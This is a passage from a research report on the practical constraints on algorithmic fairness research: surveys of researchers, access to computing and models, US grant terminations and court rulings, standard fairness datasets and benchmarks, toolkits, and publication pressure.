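*From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) found that many researchers don't do even the quick kind of fairness work, so time and money are not the whole explanation. The survey ran from February to August 2025 and covered 73 researchers in the Netherlands who work with machine learning in public health, for example to predict outbreaks or identify people at risk. About a third came from data science, and most of the others were public health researchers or epidemiologists. They worked mainly at universities, hospitals and government institutes, so the survey shows what happens when people outside computer science labs take up fairness methods.

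Only 10 of the 73 respondents used fairness metrics to check for bias. When asked how far they had taken steps to reduce bias, 33 answered "not at all" and 20 "minimal". Yet 61 of the 72 who answered a question about trade-offs would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness, and only 7 would accept none.

A lack of training seems to be part of the reason. Half of the respondents (37) said their organisation had no training on fairness, and nobody named internal training as a source of information about it. More than a third (27) did not keep up with the subject at all, and only 15 claimed a strong or full understanding of it. Even a metric that takes an afternoon to calculate is of little use to researchers who don't know which metric to choose or what to do about the result.

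Still, the low figure for fairness metrics may exaggerate the problem. Two-thirds of the respondents ran sensitivity analyses, and just over half broke down their results by demographic group. An epidemiologist who checks whether a model works equally well for men and women is doing much of what a fairness metric does, even if she doesn't call it that. Altamirano and colleagues also relied on self-reports and did not observe the respondents' work. They describe their percentages as patterns in the sample, not estimates for all Dutch researchers.

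Respondents also named their main challenges in using machine learning in general. Of the 73, 52 named making data systems work together and 50 named getting access to data, compared with 30 for legal and regulatory requirements and 29 for computing power. A data-sharing agreement would probably help more of them than more powerful computers would.

### Computing power and access to models

Computing matters more to labs that study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they depend on GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run these models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. In the same year, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch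 AI identified none from academia.

Four GPUs are enough for much research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) examined papers on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. The median accepted paper used four GPUs and had five authors. The mean was about 46 GPUs because a few projects used far more than the rest. Papers from institutions with more total computing power tended to get more citations, but the number of GPUs alone made only a modest difference. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) drew the conclusion in its title from papers at leading language technology conferences. Neither result shows that computing power is unimportant, because researchers choose projects they have the machines to finish.

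Researchers with limited computing often study bias in small models. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested three language models for bias in their advice about universities. All three had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single GPU. The researchers chose these models because other people could download them and repeat the work, and because models of similar size are easier to compare. These are good scientific reasons, and using small models also makes the study cheap. But the results don't automatically apply to the much larger models that most people use.

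A lab can test those larger models too, by sending them questions over the internet and paying for the answers. Suppose it writes 500 loan applications in standard English, then rewrites each in a dialect without changing the facts. If a model recommends refusing more of the dialect versions, the lab has found a bias without seeing inside the model. Outside researchers have made important discoveries in roughly this way. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes work showing that several widely used models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs, although the same models described African Americans positively when asked directly.

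Finding out where such a bias comes from is much harder. A company first trains a model on text and then adjusts its behaviour in further rounds of training, and either stage could create the bias or hide it. To tell which stage is responsible, researchers need copies of the model saved at successive stages, and few companies provide them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that nearly all the research they review came from people outside the major AI companies, who had no access to the models' internals, their training data or the settings used in products. They also say that other kinds of safety evaluators have begun to get deeper access, while researchers who study bias have not. They want companies to share the saved copies, disclose data sources and keep old models available, so that researchers can check whether bias is growing from one generation to the next.

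Their article is a commentary, and its statement about access rests on their knowledge of the field, not on a survey of who has applied and been refused. But *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) describes a similar problem. It compared ways of identifying how news stories present an issue, and the best-performing language model was Anthropic's Claude. The paper warns that such models are expensive and that researchers cannot properly audit them. A lab may therefore have to choose between the model that works best and one it can examine.

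Shared national computers can give labs more computing time, but not access to a company's training data. In the United States, a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computing research, awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. But universities with the most research activity accounted for about 71 per cent of users of earlier national resources between 2014 and 2023.

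### Coding agents and simulated participants

AI coding agents write and run programs with little supervision, which should make production work in fairness research faster. There is little direct evidence of how much time they save on fairness projects, and Bo and colleagues did not ask about it. But such agents were already common when they ran their survey, and lack of time was still the highest-rated barrier. Interviewees described delays in recruitment, funding decisions, ethics approval and partnerships, and none complained that programming took too long.

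That is weak evidence, because the survey has no earlier round to compare with. Recruitment may have been at least as slow five years ago. The answers fit the idea that coding agents speed up production work and leave most articulation work unchanged, but the study didn't measure either effect.

Simulating participants is a more radical shortcut. A researcher asks a language model to answer as if it were, for example, a 50-year-old woman who has been refused a bank loan, and repeats this for hundreds of invented people. The researcher doesn't have to recruit anyone or, usually, wait for an ethics committee. Bo and colleagues say that researchers already use simulations to study how people react to AI, and that this saves time and money but reduces validity, because the simulation may not capture the harm being studied. One of their interviewees, a student in philosophy and ethics, thought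 that simulation might still be the more practical way to study effects on very large populations.

The method is particularly weak for research on bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that language models reproduce many human biases seen in psychological experiments, often in exaggerated form. A model that simulates a refused applicant may therefore add stereotypes about such applicants to the data. It may be useful for testing a questionnaire before real people see it, but its answers don't come from the experience of being refused. Using a model this way is a more extreme version of asking colleagues to stand in for users, as one of the European researchers did.

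### More proposals for each grant

Whatever the tools save, somebody still has to pay the people in the lab. In the 2025 financial year, Allen and Taufer report, the NSF's total funding held steady but it made about 20 per cent fewer new grants. The share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent. Dividing one by each rate gives the number of proposals behind every successful one:

1 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 3.8, and 1 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.3

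If proposals take as long to write as before, researchers as a group now spend almost 40 per cent more time writing them for each grant awarded. Writing an unsuccessful proposal is pure articulation work, because it produces no research. US grants contribute to a university's overheads, but Allen and Taufer point out that this money does not make up for the effort spent on failed proposals.

A well-funded university can employ people to prepare budgets and can release professors from teaching while they write proposals, but elsewhere professors do everything themselves. Among computing departments that grant doctorates, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. Allen and Taufer worry that researchers will increasingly study whatever is fundable, but they present this as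 a question for the field to investigate and offer no data on whether it has happened.

The wording of a funding call can also favour one kind of research. Bo and colleagues cite grant programmes from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute that asked mainly for technical safety work, and argue that such calls discourage researchers from proposing human research. However, one of their interviewees, who reviews grant applications, had seen promising moves towards including sociotechnical projects.

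The senior researchers in Europe in the earlier interviews already worked towards what they had promised their funders. Altamirano and colleagues suggest that funders there could promote fairness work by requiring grant holders to report how their models perform for different groups. A metric would be the easiest way to meet this requirement. The requirement would help the Dutch researchers who currently calculate no metrics, but it would do little for a lab that wants to interview people.

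### The American grant terminations

The United States government has gone further and ended research grants that were already running. In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed several executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), efforts to include people from different groups and treat them fairly. According to *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, one order accused government bodies and universities, among others, of using "immoral race- and sex-based preferences" that can violate civil rights law. Another, according to the ruling, told every agency to list the organisations that had received federal money for DEI or environmental justice since January 2021.

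The NSF announced new priorities on 18 April 2025. AERA's *National Science Foundation Issues Statement on Priorities, Cancels Chunk of Ongoing Grants* quotes its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, as saying that efforts to broaden participation in science "should not preference some groups at the expense of others". Research whose impact was limited to groups defined by protected characteristics, such as race or sex, no longer fitted the agency's priorities. The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) reported that the agency also stopped prioritising research on misinformation, which it said could infringe Americans' right to free speech, and that it said it wanted to spend taxpayers' money efficiently. The Department of Government Efficiency, which the president had set up to cut spending, praised the NSF for cancelling 402 "wasteful"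 DEI grants and put the savings at $233 million.

The policy has supporters outside the government. In *Gravy Train Ends*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, Stepman (2026) welcomed a steep fall in NSF grants to DEI-related projects and called the policies the administration was dismantling noxious and in many cases illegal.

Many of the affected researchers say that the government has misdescribed their work. Tammie Visintainer, a science educator at San José State University who lost funding for two projects, told Science that "we don't exclude anybody" (*NSF's grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups*). Others object to the procedure. The NSF normally lets scientists dispute its funding decisions, but Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported in The New York Times that it allowed no appeal against these cuts.

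It is unclear how the new wording applies to research on fairness in machine learning. In a passage that the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) sent to its researchers, the NSF made an exception for projects that focus on protected characteristics when this is "intrinsic to the research question" and fits the agency's priorities. A study that compares a model's errors for men and women seems to meet the first condition, because it has to look at sex. A project that works with one community could more easily look like research with a narrow impact. But the second condition lets the agency decide. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reports that a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information was among those who lost their grants.

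Researchers did not always learn why their grants ended. In its letters, the NSF said only that the grants no longer served its goals or priorities. The Spokesman-Review reported that Casey Fiesler, who was studying how to teach people about AI, received no official explanation and guessed that the reason was the word "misinformation" in the project summary. The NSF had earlier reviewed grants that contained words related to DEI. Researchers who can't tell whether a grant ended because of its topic, its method or a single word will find it hard to write the next proposal.

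### What the courts have restored

Several groups of researchers went to court, with different results. Six researchers at the University of California sued in June 2025 on behalf of colleagues across the university, and within three weeks a judge ordered the NSF and two other agencies to reinstate their grants. In August the NSF suspended about 300 more grants at the university's Los Angeles campus. The judge ruled that the suspensions violated the earlier order, and funding had started again by mid-August, according to Duke Law's *Thakur v. Trump*.

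In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld only part of the order. It kept the protection for researchers who had lost grants because of the DEI orders, since the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment right to free speech by singling out those grants for the views they seemed to express. It removed the protection for researchers whose grants had ended by form letter with no specific explanation. Their claim was essentially about money owed under a contract, and the court thought the trial judge probably had no power to hear it. The court was following an August 2025 Supreme Court decision about grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

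Oddly, this means a researcher is better protected if there is evidence that the government objected to the project's viewpoint than if it gave no real reason. The remaining protection stays in place because the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal on 16 November 2026, as CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) reported. News organisations disagree about how much money is involved. LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) put it at roughly a billion dollars, and the Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) at $150 million.

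The order is also temporary and covers only the University of California. The researchers asked for a final ruling in July 2026, according to their lawyers' timeline (Farella Braun + Martel, *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*). Elsewhere, organisations representing thousands of scientists tried to stop the NSF from ending more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion, but a judge refused to intervene while the case continued (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn*). Two labs with similar projects may therefore be in quite different positions because only one is at the University of California.

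### Effects on labs so far

The best-documented effect is that projects stopped. The California researchers told the court that the terminations had disrupted their work, damaged their reputations and forced them to spend time looking for other money. The judges accepted this as enough to let the case proceed. At Northwestern University, a team that introduced school students to earth science could not continue after losing its NSF grant. In The Daily Northwestern's *Stuck in limbo* (2025), the team's leader said that the department had also lost five professors, about a third of its staff, and that it was not possible to ask for help to keep the project going. None of these cases concerns fairness in machine learning, but a computing lab that loses a grant would face the same search for money.

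The cuts also reached fields that computer scientists might work with. By 21 May 2025, the NSF's list of terminated grants included 800 in science education and nearly 300 in the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations*. A computing lab whose own grant is safe may therefore find that a sociologist it hoped to work with has no funding, though the figures do not show how many such collaborations ended.

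Other predictions have less evidence behind them. Within days of the cuts, Jon Freeman, a psychologist at Columbia University who lost a grant for research on how people perceive faces, told Zimmer and Miller that American science would need at least ten years to recover. Health research, which funds some work on medical AI, shows signs of continuing trouble. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) described an analysis of 336 funding opportunities that the NIH had forecast and still listed as open. For 205 of them, the promised date had passed without a full announcement.

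The fairness projects among the terminated grants are hard to count because the labels are unreliable. In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz published a list of 3,483 NSF grants that he said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives". Education Week (2025) reported that slightly more than half of the grants the NSF had terminated by spring 2025 were on the list, but ProPublica had found that many of the listed grants had nothing to do with DEI. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a cancelled study of retinal cells whose summary mentioned the cells' "diversity", although why it was cancelled is unclear. A total for "DEI grants" may therefore include biology studies and leave out fairness projects with neutral titles.

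The terminations may eventually affect what kind of fairness research American labs do more than how much they do. A lab that loses its grant can still download a dataset and compare error rates, at a cost closer to that of the $1,000 paper than the $300,000 study. It is much less likely to be able to pay interviewers or participants. The costs that Bo and colleagues describe make this shift likely, but the evidence on the cuts so far consists of grant counts and individual cases, which don't show what the labs worked on afterwards.

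## How do ready-made datasets, metrics and toolkits shape the research?

A lab with no grant can still run a fairness experiment, because other people have already collected the data, defined the metrics and written the software, and much of it is free. These materials probably do more than anything else to make computational fairness research feasible, and they make it cheaper, as ready-made DNA probes did for the cancer labs in Fujimura's study. But a lab that starts from a downloaded dataset can study only the people, characteristics and decisions that somebody else chose to record.

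### A typical experiment

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested whether common methods for reducing bias still work on artificial data designed to protect people's privacy. Much of their procedure is typical of the field. They used four public datasets, including Adult, which contains about 48,000 Americans' answers to a 1994 census survey. A model uses details such as education and job to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

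Choosing a dataset involves several smaller choices, such as which version of the file to use and which columns to give the model, and papers often leave these unstated. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers published up to 2021. Of the 262 uses that involved a prediction, half were described without making clear which columns the model used, and 16 per cent without enough information to work out what the model was predicting. The code was available for only 39 per cent of the 280 uses.

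The researcher then encodes the protected attribute, a characteristic covered by discrimination law, such as sex, race or age. Much of the software expects a 0 or a 1, so attributes with more than two values have to be split into two groups. In a dataset from a Portuguese bank, *FairRF* (2026) splits customers at age 25 and *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) splits them at 40, so a 30-year-old belongs to the older group in the first study and the younger group in the second.

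Race usually has more than two categories, so researchers drop some groups or merge them. Simson and colleagues looked at 69 papers that used the COMPAS dataset, which ProPublica compiled about defendants in Broward County, Florida, to investigate the risk score of the same name. The dataset has six racial categories. Ten of the papers did not explain how they handled these categories. Of the other 59, 38 removed some groups, 20 merged groups and one kept all six. Only two groups remained in 53 of the papers, most often Black and white defendants.

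Angelozzi and Arcolezi then trained their models on 60 per cent of the records, used 20 per cent to tune some of the corrections and kept the rest for testing. Chance affects several of these steps, so they repeated each experiment 20 times. They trained three standard kinds of model, with settings close to the defaults, and computed three fairness metrics. One was the difference in selection rates, as in the earlier loan example. The other two compared the groups on how accurate the model was and how often it recognised people who earned more than $50,000.

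Finally, the researcher applies a correction and computes the metrics again. Some corrections change the training data, for example by giving more weight to women with high incomes. Others add a fairness constraint to training or adjust the decisions afterwards, as the lender with two thresholds did. The paper then reports how much fairer the model became and how much accuracy it lost. To check those numbers, a reader also needs to know how the researcher split the data, filled in missing values and set up the model. A paper without code may not include these details.

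### What merging can hide

Suppose a lender's records contain three groups. Group A has 1,000 applicants, and the lender approved 50 per cent of them. Group B has 100 applicants and an approval rate of 30 per cent, and group C has 50 applicants and a rate of 60 per cent. Group B is therefore 20 percentage points behind A, while C is 10 points ahead. If the researcher merges B and C into a single "other" group, its approval rate is:

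(30 + 30) ÷ (100 + 50) = 60 ÷ 150 = 40%

The reported gap to A falls from 20 points to 10, although the lender has not changed any decisions. Removing C would have left the 20-point gap visible, but the study would then have had no results for C.

A correction can make this worse. To close the 10-point gap, the lender has to approve 15 more people from the merged group, since 75 out of 150 is 50 per cent. If the 15 refused applicants with the highest scores all belong to C, approving them brings the metric to zero but raises C's approval rate to 90 per cent and leaves B's at 30.

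Researchers do have a reason to merge small groups. If they keep a fifth of these records for testing, the test set will include only about ten people from C, and a single decision will change the group's approval rate by about 10 percentage points. Simson and colleagues accept that results for small groups are unstable, but they want researchers to report the uncertainty instead of removing the groups. They also want researchers to say whether a method works with more than two groups.

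### Three old datasets

By 2021 much fairness research relied on a few datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found 558 fairness papers from major machine learning and fairness conferences and workshops held between 2014 and June 2021. The papers used 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared only once. Adult appeared in 118 papers, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit, a set of loan records from a bank in southern Germany, in 35. Fabris and colleagues think these three became standard because influential early work used them, which gave later researchers a reason to do the same.

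Some ready-made datasets have serious problems. COMPAS records rearrests, not new offences, and the difference can depend on which neighbourhoods the police patrol. The loans in German Credit date from 1973 to 1975. One of the dataset's codes covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced, so researchers can't tell every borrower's sex, although the original documentation suggested they could. Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 papers using the dataset still reported extracting sex from it.

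Adult's main weakness, though a less obvious one, is its income threshold of $50,000, which was high in 1994. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to their source and rebuilt the dataset with people's actual incomes. About 76 per cent of people earned less than the threshold, as did 88 per cent of Black people and 89 per cent of women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for all of them. A standard model was 85 per cent accurate overall, but 91 per cent accurate for Black people and 93 per cent for women, whereas models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues lowered the threshold to around $25,000, equalising the selection rates reduced accuracy considerably more than it had at $50,000. More than 300 papers had used Adult by then, and some of them may have underestimated how much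 accuracy is usually lost when a model is made fairer.

Ding and colleagues also released a replacement, Folktables, which builds prediction tasks from a much larger census survey. It has five ready-made tasks, including predicting income, employment and public health insurance coverage, for every US state and each year from 2014 to 2018. The national income task for 2018 has about 1.66 million records. With these data, they could show that the same correction has quite different effects in different states, which supports Selbst and colleagues' warning about moving a method from one place to another.

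Researchers adopted Folktables quickly but kept using Adult. Simson and colleagues counted 13 uses of Adult, 10 of Folktables and 8 of COMPAS in papers from two 2023 conferences. Adult made up 20 per cent of all dataset uses, down from 30 per cent in their main sample.

Researchers were still using the old datasets in 2025 and 2026. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists 48 studies that used Adult, 37 that used German Credit and 30 that used COMPAS. A review like this mostly covers earlier work, but new experiments use the same data. *FairRF* uses all three, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses Adult and COMPAS to test whether language models can reduce bias. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) relies mainly on 120 tasks from the newer census survey and uses the three old datasets as an additional check. These examples show that the old datasets are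 still acceptable in new research, but not what share of it uses them.

### The case for using them anyway

A standard dataset saves a lab from negotiating with a bank or a court, and it already contains protected attributes. Researchers also need to compare a new method with older ones to judge it, which is easiest on data that other researchers have already used. Fabris and colleagues add that a familiar dataset reassures readers that the researchers did not make up data to suit their algorithm. The Adult dataset has faults, but it has better origins than many machine learning datasets. Trained interviewers collected the answers from people who had agreed to take part, and the Census Bureau designed the original sample to represent the US population.

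Researchers who know that the standard datasets have problems may still feel obliged to use them. The thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes newer census data because of these problems, but it also keeps Adult, COMPAS and a corrected version of German Credit because they are the field's "*de facto* benchmark".

Two papers that name the same dataset may not have used the same data, which weakens the argument from comparability. Simson and colleagues looked at nine papers that used the Portuguese bank dataset and found seven different combinations of file version, protected attribute and coding. They trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation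 between the fairness rankings was only 0.04. The second-fairest model under one combination was the second least fair under another.

Some researchers still treat the standard datasets as ready to use. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes its five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, as needing no additional cleaning. But according to Fabris and colleagues, COMPAS needs more preparation than ProPublica gave it, and the field has no standard way to prepare it.

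Shared data preparation would restore much of the comparability between studies. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) released FairGround, free software that downloads 44 datasets and prepares each one in a documented way. They used it to test seven correction methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes, and no method was consistently the best. Software like this lets a lab add less familiar datasets with little extra work, which weakens the argument that using them takes too much effort. It does not solve the problem of merged groups, because some correction methods accept only two groups. To test all seven methods in the same way, the researchers had to reduce every protected attribute to a majority and a minority, a practice three of them had criticised a year earlier.

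### Benchmarks for language models

Research on language models has its own standard benchmarks. *PBBQ* (2025), which introduces a Persian version of BBQ, describes the main English ones. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one not, and StereoSet has about 18,000 examples. BBQ has about 58,000 multiple-choice questions. Some of these questions leave out the information needed to answer, so a model that picks a particular person instead of a neutral option may be relying on a stereotype. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (November 2026) uses all three benchmarks.

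BBQ may no longer be very useful for studying bias in the largest models. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, rebuilt ten bias tests and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. On their version of BBQ, which concerned gender and occupations, the models mostly gave the neutral answer. Eight of the other tests found gender bias but ranked the models differently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. The direction of the bias also varied between tests. The models mostly favoured women when choosing between equally good job candidates, but tended to follow traditional stereotypes when writing freely.

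Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so part of the disagreement could be noise. Guey and colleagues therefore added six weaker models, which differed more from one another. Several tests became more internally consistent, but their results still did not agree. This suggests that the tests measure different things, although the study was too small to rule out weak agreement. A lab that uses one test can reasonably report that it found bias, but it should not use the score to rank models.

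A lab that uses a ready-made benchmark also adopts its question format, which may determine whether a model looks biased at all. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing benchmarks into two formats. For example, the question in the first format might be whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and in the second whether it should hire Mary or James. They scored each model's preference from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. On RedditBias, a benchmark of stereotypes, the large version of Llama 3.1 had a gender score of about 0.13 in the first format and 0.75 in the second. The two formats gave similar results when the question contained enough information to answer it.

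### Why some characteristics are missing

None of the 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues studied contained data on religion or belief. Three contained data on disability or health, but no experiment treated these as protected attributes. In the papers from 2023, they found isolated experiments on disability and sexual orientation, but still none on religion.

European law is part of the reason. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally prohibits using data about a person's racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. The prohibition doesn't cover sex or age, which probably helps explain why they are easier to find. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias,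 but only for providers of high-risk systems, so a university lab that only studies such systems may not benefit.

A European lab can therefore often study race or health lawfully, but it must first establish which exception applies, arrange the safeguards and persuade whoever holds the data to share them. The legal researcher in the NoBIAS network who found a lawful way to collect racial data did some of this articulation work for colleagues. In many cases the data may not exist, for example because a lender never asked applicants about their religion.

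Data protection only partly explains why researchers neglect some attributes. Simson and colleagues point out that many datasets contain information about income or wealth, but researchers seldom ask whether a model discriminates against poor people. They more often use this information as the thing to predict, as in the Adult dataset. Disability is also difficult to record because it covers many conditions that do not fit easily into one column.

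Many European labs find it easiest to use data about Americans. Nearly 60 per cent of the datasets in FairGround come from the United States. Fabris and colleagues warn that defendants can be trivially identified from the details in COMPAS, which also includes their race and criminal history. American categories may also hide the groups that a European lab wants to study. The US government has classified people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so researchers cannot use a dataset with those categories to test whether a model treats them differently from other white people.

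Angelozzi and Arcolezi studied artificial records because these could make data easier to access. Software learns statistical patterns from real records, adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one individual, and generates records of invented people. A bank may be more willing to share these than its real records. The noise can make a model less accurate and less fair, but corrections reduced these problems somewhat, and those applied after training were generally the most reliable. The main experiments used real records to tune the corrections and test the models, so a lab would probably still need some access to real data.

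### How people use fairness toolkits

In 2022 IBM's fairness toolkit, AI Fairness 360, had about 70 metrics and nine correction methods, so a lab could compare several methods without programming each one. Angelozzi and Arcolezi chose it partly because differences between custom implementations could have distorted their comparison. But its correction methods are built for two groups and two outcomes, which they gave as one reason for reducing all their tasks to that form. The software therefore influenced which question the study could answer.

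Most of the evidence about toolkit users comes from companies. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 industry practitioners try AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn for the first time. Each participant first built a model to predict which Portuguese school pupils needed extra tutoring. They then explored both toolkits and used one to look for and correct unfairness in the model, while thinking aloud. Deng and colleagues also surveyed 56 practitioners.

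The participants wanted toolkits that were quick to learn, fitted into their existing software, taught them about fairness and helped them explain the results to non-technical colleagues. Some misused the toolkits, largely because their employers gave them little time for fairness work. The participants spent an hour with unfamiliar software, so the study shows more about their first impressions than their habits, but doctoral students who need a result before a deadline might well make similar mistakes.

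For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from companies and research institutions. They asked each person how they would develop a model. Those who did not know the toolkits then had a tutorial on one and did a second task, so the researchers could compare their approach before and after. The toolkits made participants more aware of algorithmic fairness and more likely to use metrics and corrections. They made no difference to whether participants considered wider harms or whether the system should be built at all. Some participants treated fairness as a box to tick and did not think about the limits of the metrics.

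This somewhat supports the worry that metrics narrow people's idea of fairness, an effect Fahimi and colleagues could only infer from their interviews. But Balayn and colleagues also found that training and organisational incentives affected how people used the toolkits, so the software is only partly responsible. They recruited some participants through the toolkits' online channels, and these people were probably more interested in fairness than most.

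A lab that relies on a toolkit also needs somebody to maintain it. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) found 62 open-source fairness tools, but developers had updated the code of only 32 per cent of them within the past year. A tool without recent updates may still work, but a lab may have to repair it when other software changes.

Some labs could avoid specialised tools. Parziale and colleagues tested whether ordinary data preparation can reduce bias. They ran 45 experiments, trying eight techniques on five standard datasets and comparing each result with an unmodified model. Filling in missing values and oversampling, which adds records from an underrepresented category, gave a good balance between fairness and performance. These techniques are familiar to anyone who trains models, so using them takes little extra time or learning.

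Parziale and colleagues found significant improvements in finance but none in economics. They used only one dataset for each field, German Credit for finance and Adult for economics, so the difference may come from the datasets rather than the fields. For German Credit they compared borrowers by gender, but the group they labelled as divorced, separated and married women also contains the single men.

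## Do publication incentives push researchers towards narrower fairness work?

Publication pressure is a common explanation for why fairness research stays so close to datasets and metrics. Early-career researchers need frequent papers at selective conferences, where reviewers reward new methods that beat the best existing ones for the same task. A ready-made dataset can save a lab months, and in computer science a few months can decide whether a student has a paper. Work with affected people or partner organisations takes months and may never produce a paper. Researchers therefore choose problems they can finish before the next deadline, and in fairness research those are usually computational.

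The pressure to publish is easy to document, but its effect on which topics researchers choose is much harder to show. For example, a researcher who needs three papers a year and also enjoys working with metrics would choose the same projects without the pressure.

### The risk of a single slow project

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and accepted 24.5 per cent of them, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a single deadline for full papers, 6 May, with decisions due on 24 September. A student whose interviews overrun by a month has to wait a year or submit to another conference.

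Suppose every paper has the same chance of acceptance, about one in four. One doctoral student spends the year on an interview study and submits one paper, while another submits three computational papers. Their chances of having at least one paper accepted are:

1 − 0.755 ≈ 0.25, and 1 − 0.755³ ≈ 0.57

The second student is more than twice as likely to end the year with a publication. Real papers differ in quality, and researchers usually resubmit rejected ones elsewhere, so the actual gap may be smaller. The student with one slow project is still taking the greater risk.

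This risk matters because employers consider how many papers a researcher has published. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026), an analysis of publishing in software engineering research, states that someone with a new doctorate needs "10 good papers" to get a good academic job interview. That looks more like a rule of thumb than a measured threshold. According to the analysis, the pressure also sustains itself. As academics submit more papers, everyone has more reviewing to do and less time to judge the quality of a colleague's research, so they count papers instead.

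### What fieldwork costs doctoral students

Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, give the most direct account of what happens to slow projects. Between March and August 2025 they interviewed 26 researchers, mostly academics in richer countries, who build AI systems with and for underserved communities. The projects included systems for allocating help to homeless people and planning patrols against poachers. Only a few dealt directly with bias, such as a detector for gender-biased sentences in Hindi. But the researchers depended on partner organisations and long fieldwork, as socially oriented fairness researchers often do.

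One interviewee compared doctoral students who do this work with peers who can publish three papers a year. A student who wants a partner to use a system may spend months on engineering "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper". Getting data can take just as long. One team spent about half a year working out what data its partner had, and the partner then realised it had never collected the data the project needed. Another researcher had to send a student to intern with a partner before the partner would share anything. Some supervisors protect their doctoral students by giving the software development to master's students and undergraduates.

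Several people had adapted their papers to suit reviewers. A researcher who worked on wildlife conservation could find no venue for applied projects early in their career, so they would "smuggle it in" by writing a paper about a new method and presenting the fieldwork as an application, which meant adding technical improvements that were not very useful. One of Majumdar's co-authors had included trivial theorems for the same reason. In these cases the pressure narrowed the papers more than the projects, because the researchers did the fieldwork anyway and then wasted time making it look like methods research.

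Majumdar and colleagues conclude that academics neglect valuable projects because universities do not reward them. Their sample makes it hard to say how often this happens. They recruited people who had already published in venues for this kind of research. Of the 38 projects they discuss, including five of their own, they list 23 as deployed, yet they cite an estimate that 72 per cent of such projects never get beyond research and development. The interviewees were therefore unusually successful, and the sample probably missed people who had chosen an easier topic at the start. Publishing was also only one of the interviewees' problems. They described shortages of money, hospitals that stopped answering e-mails and volunteers who left. Majumdar and colleagues state that they value practical impact over novelty, which may have influenced which complaints they emphasised.

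Their own paper is a small piece of evidence against the idea that interviews take too long. They finished collecting data in August 2025, submitted to a conference with a January 2026 deadline, and presented the results in June 2026. But their interviews averaged only 43 minutes, and they were interviewing other researchers, whose e-mail addresses are public. People who were refused loans, for example, are much harder to find. The conference calendar may therefore favour short interviews with people who are easy to reach, without ruling out interviews altogether.

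### Different reviewers, different demands

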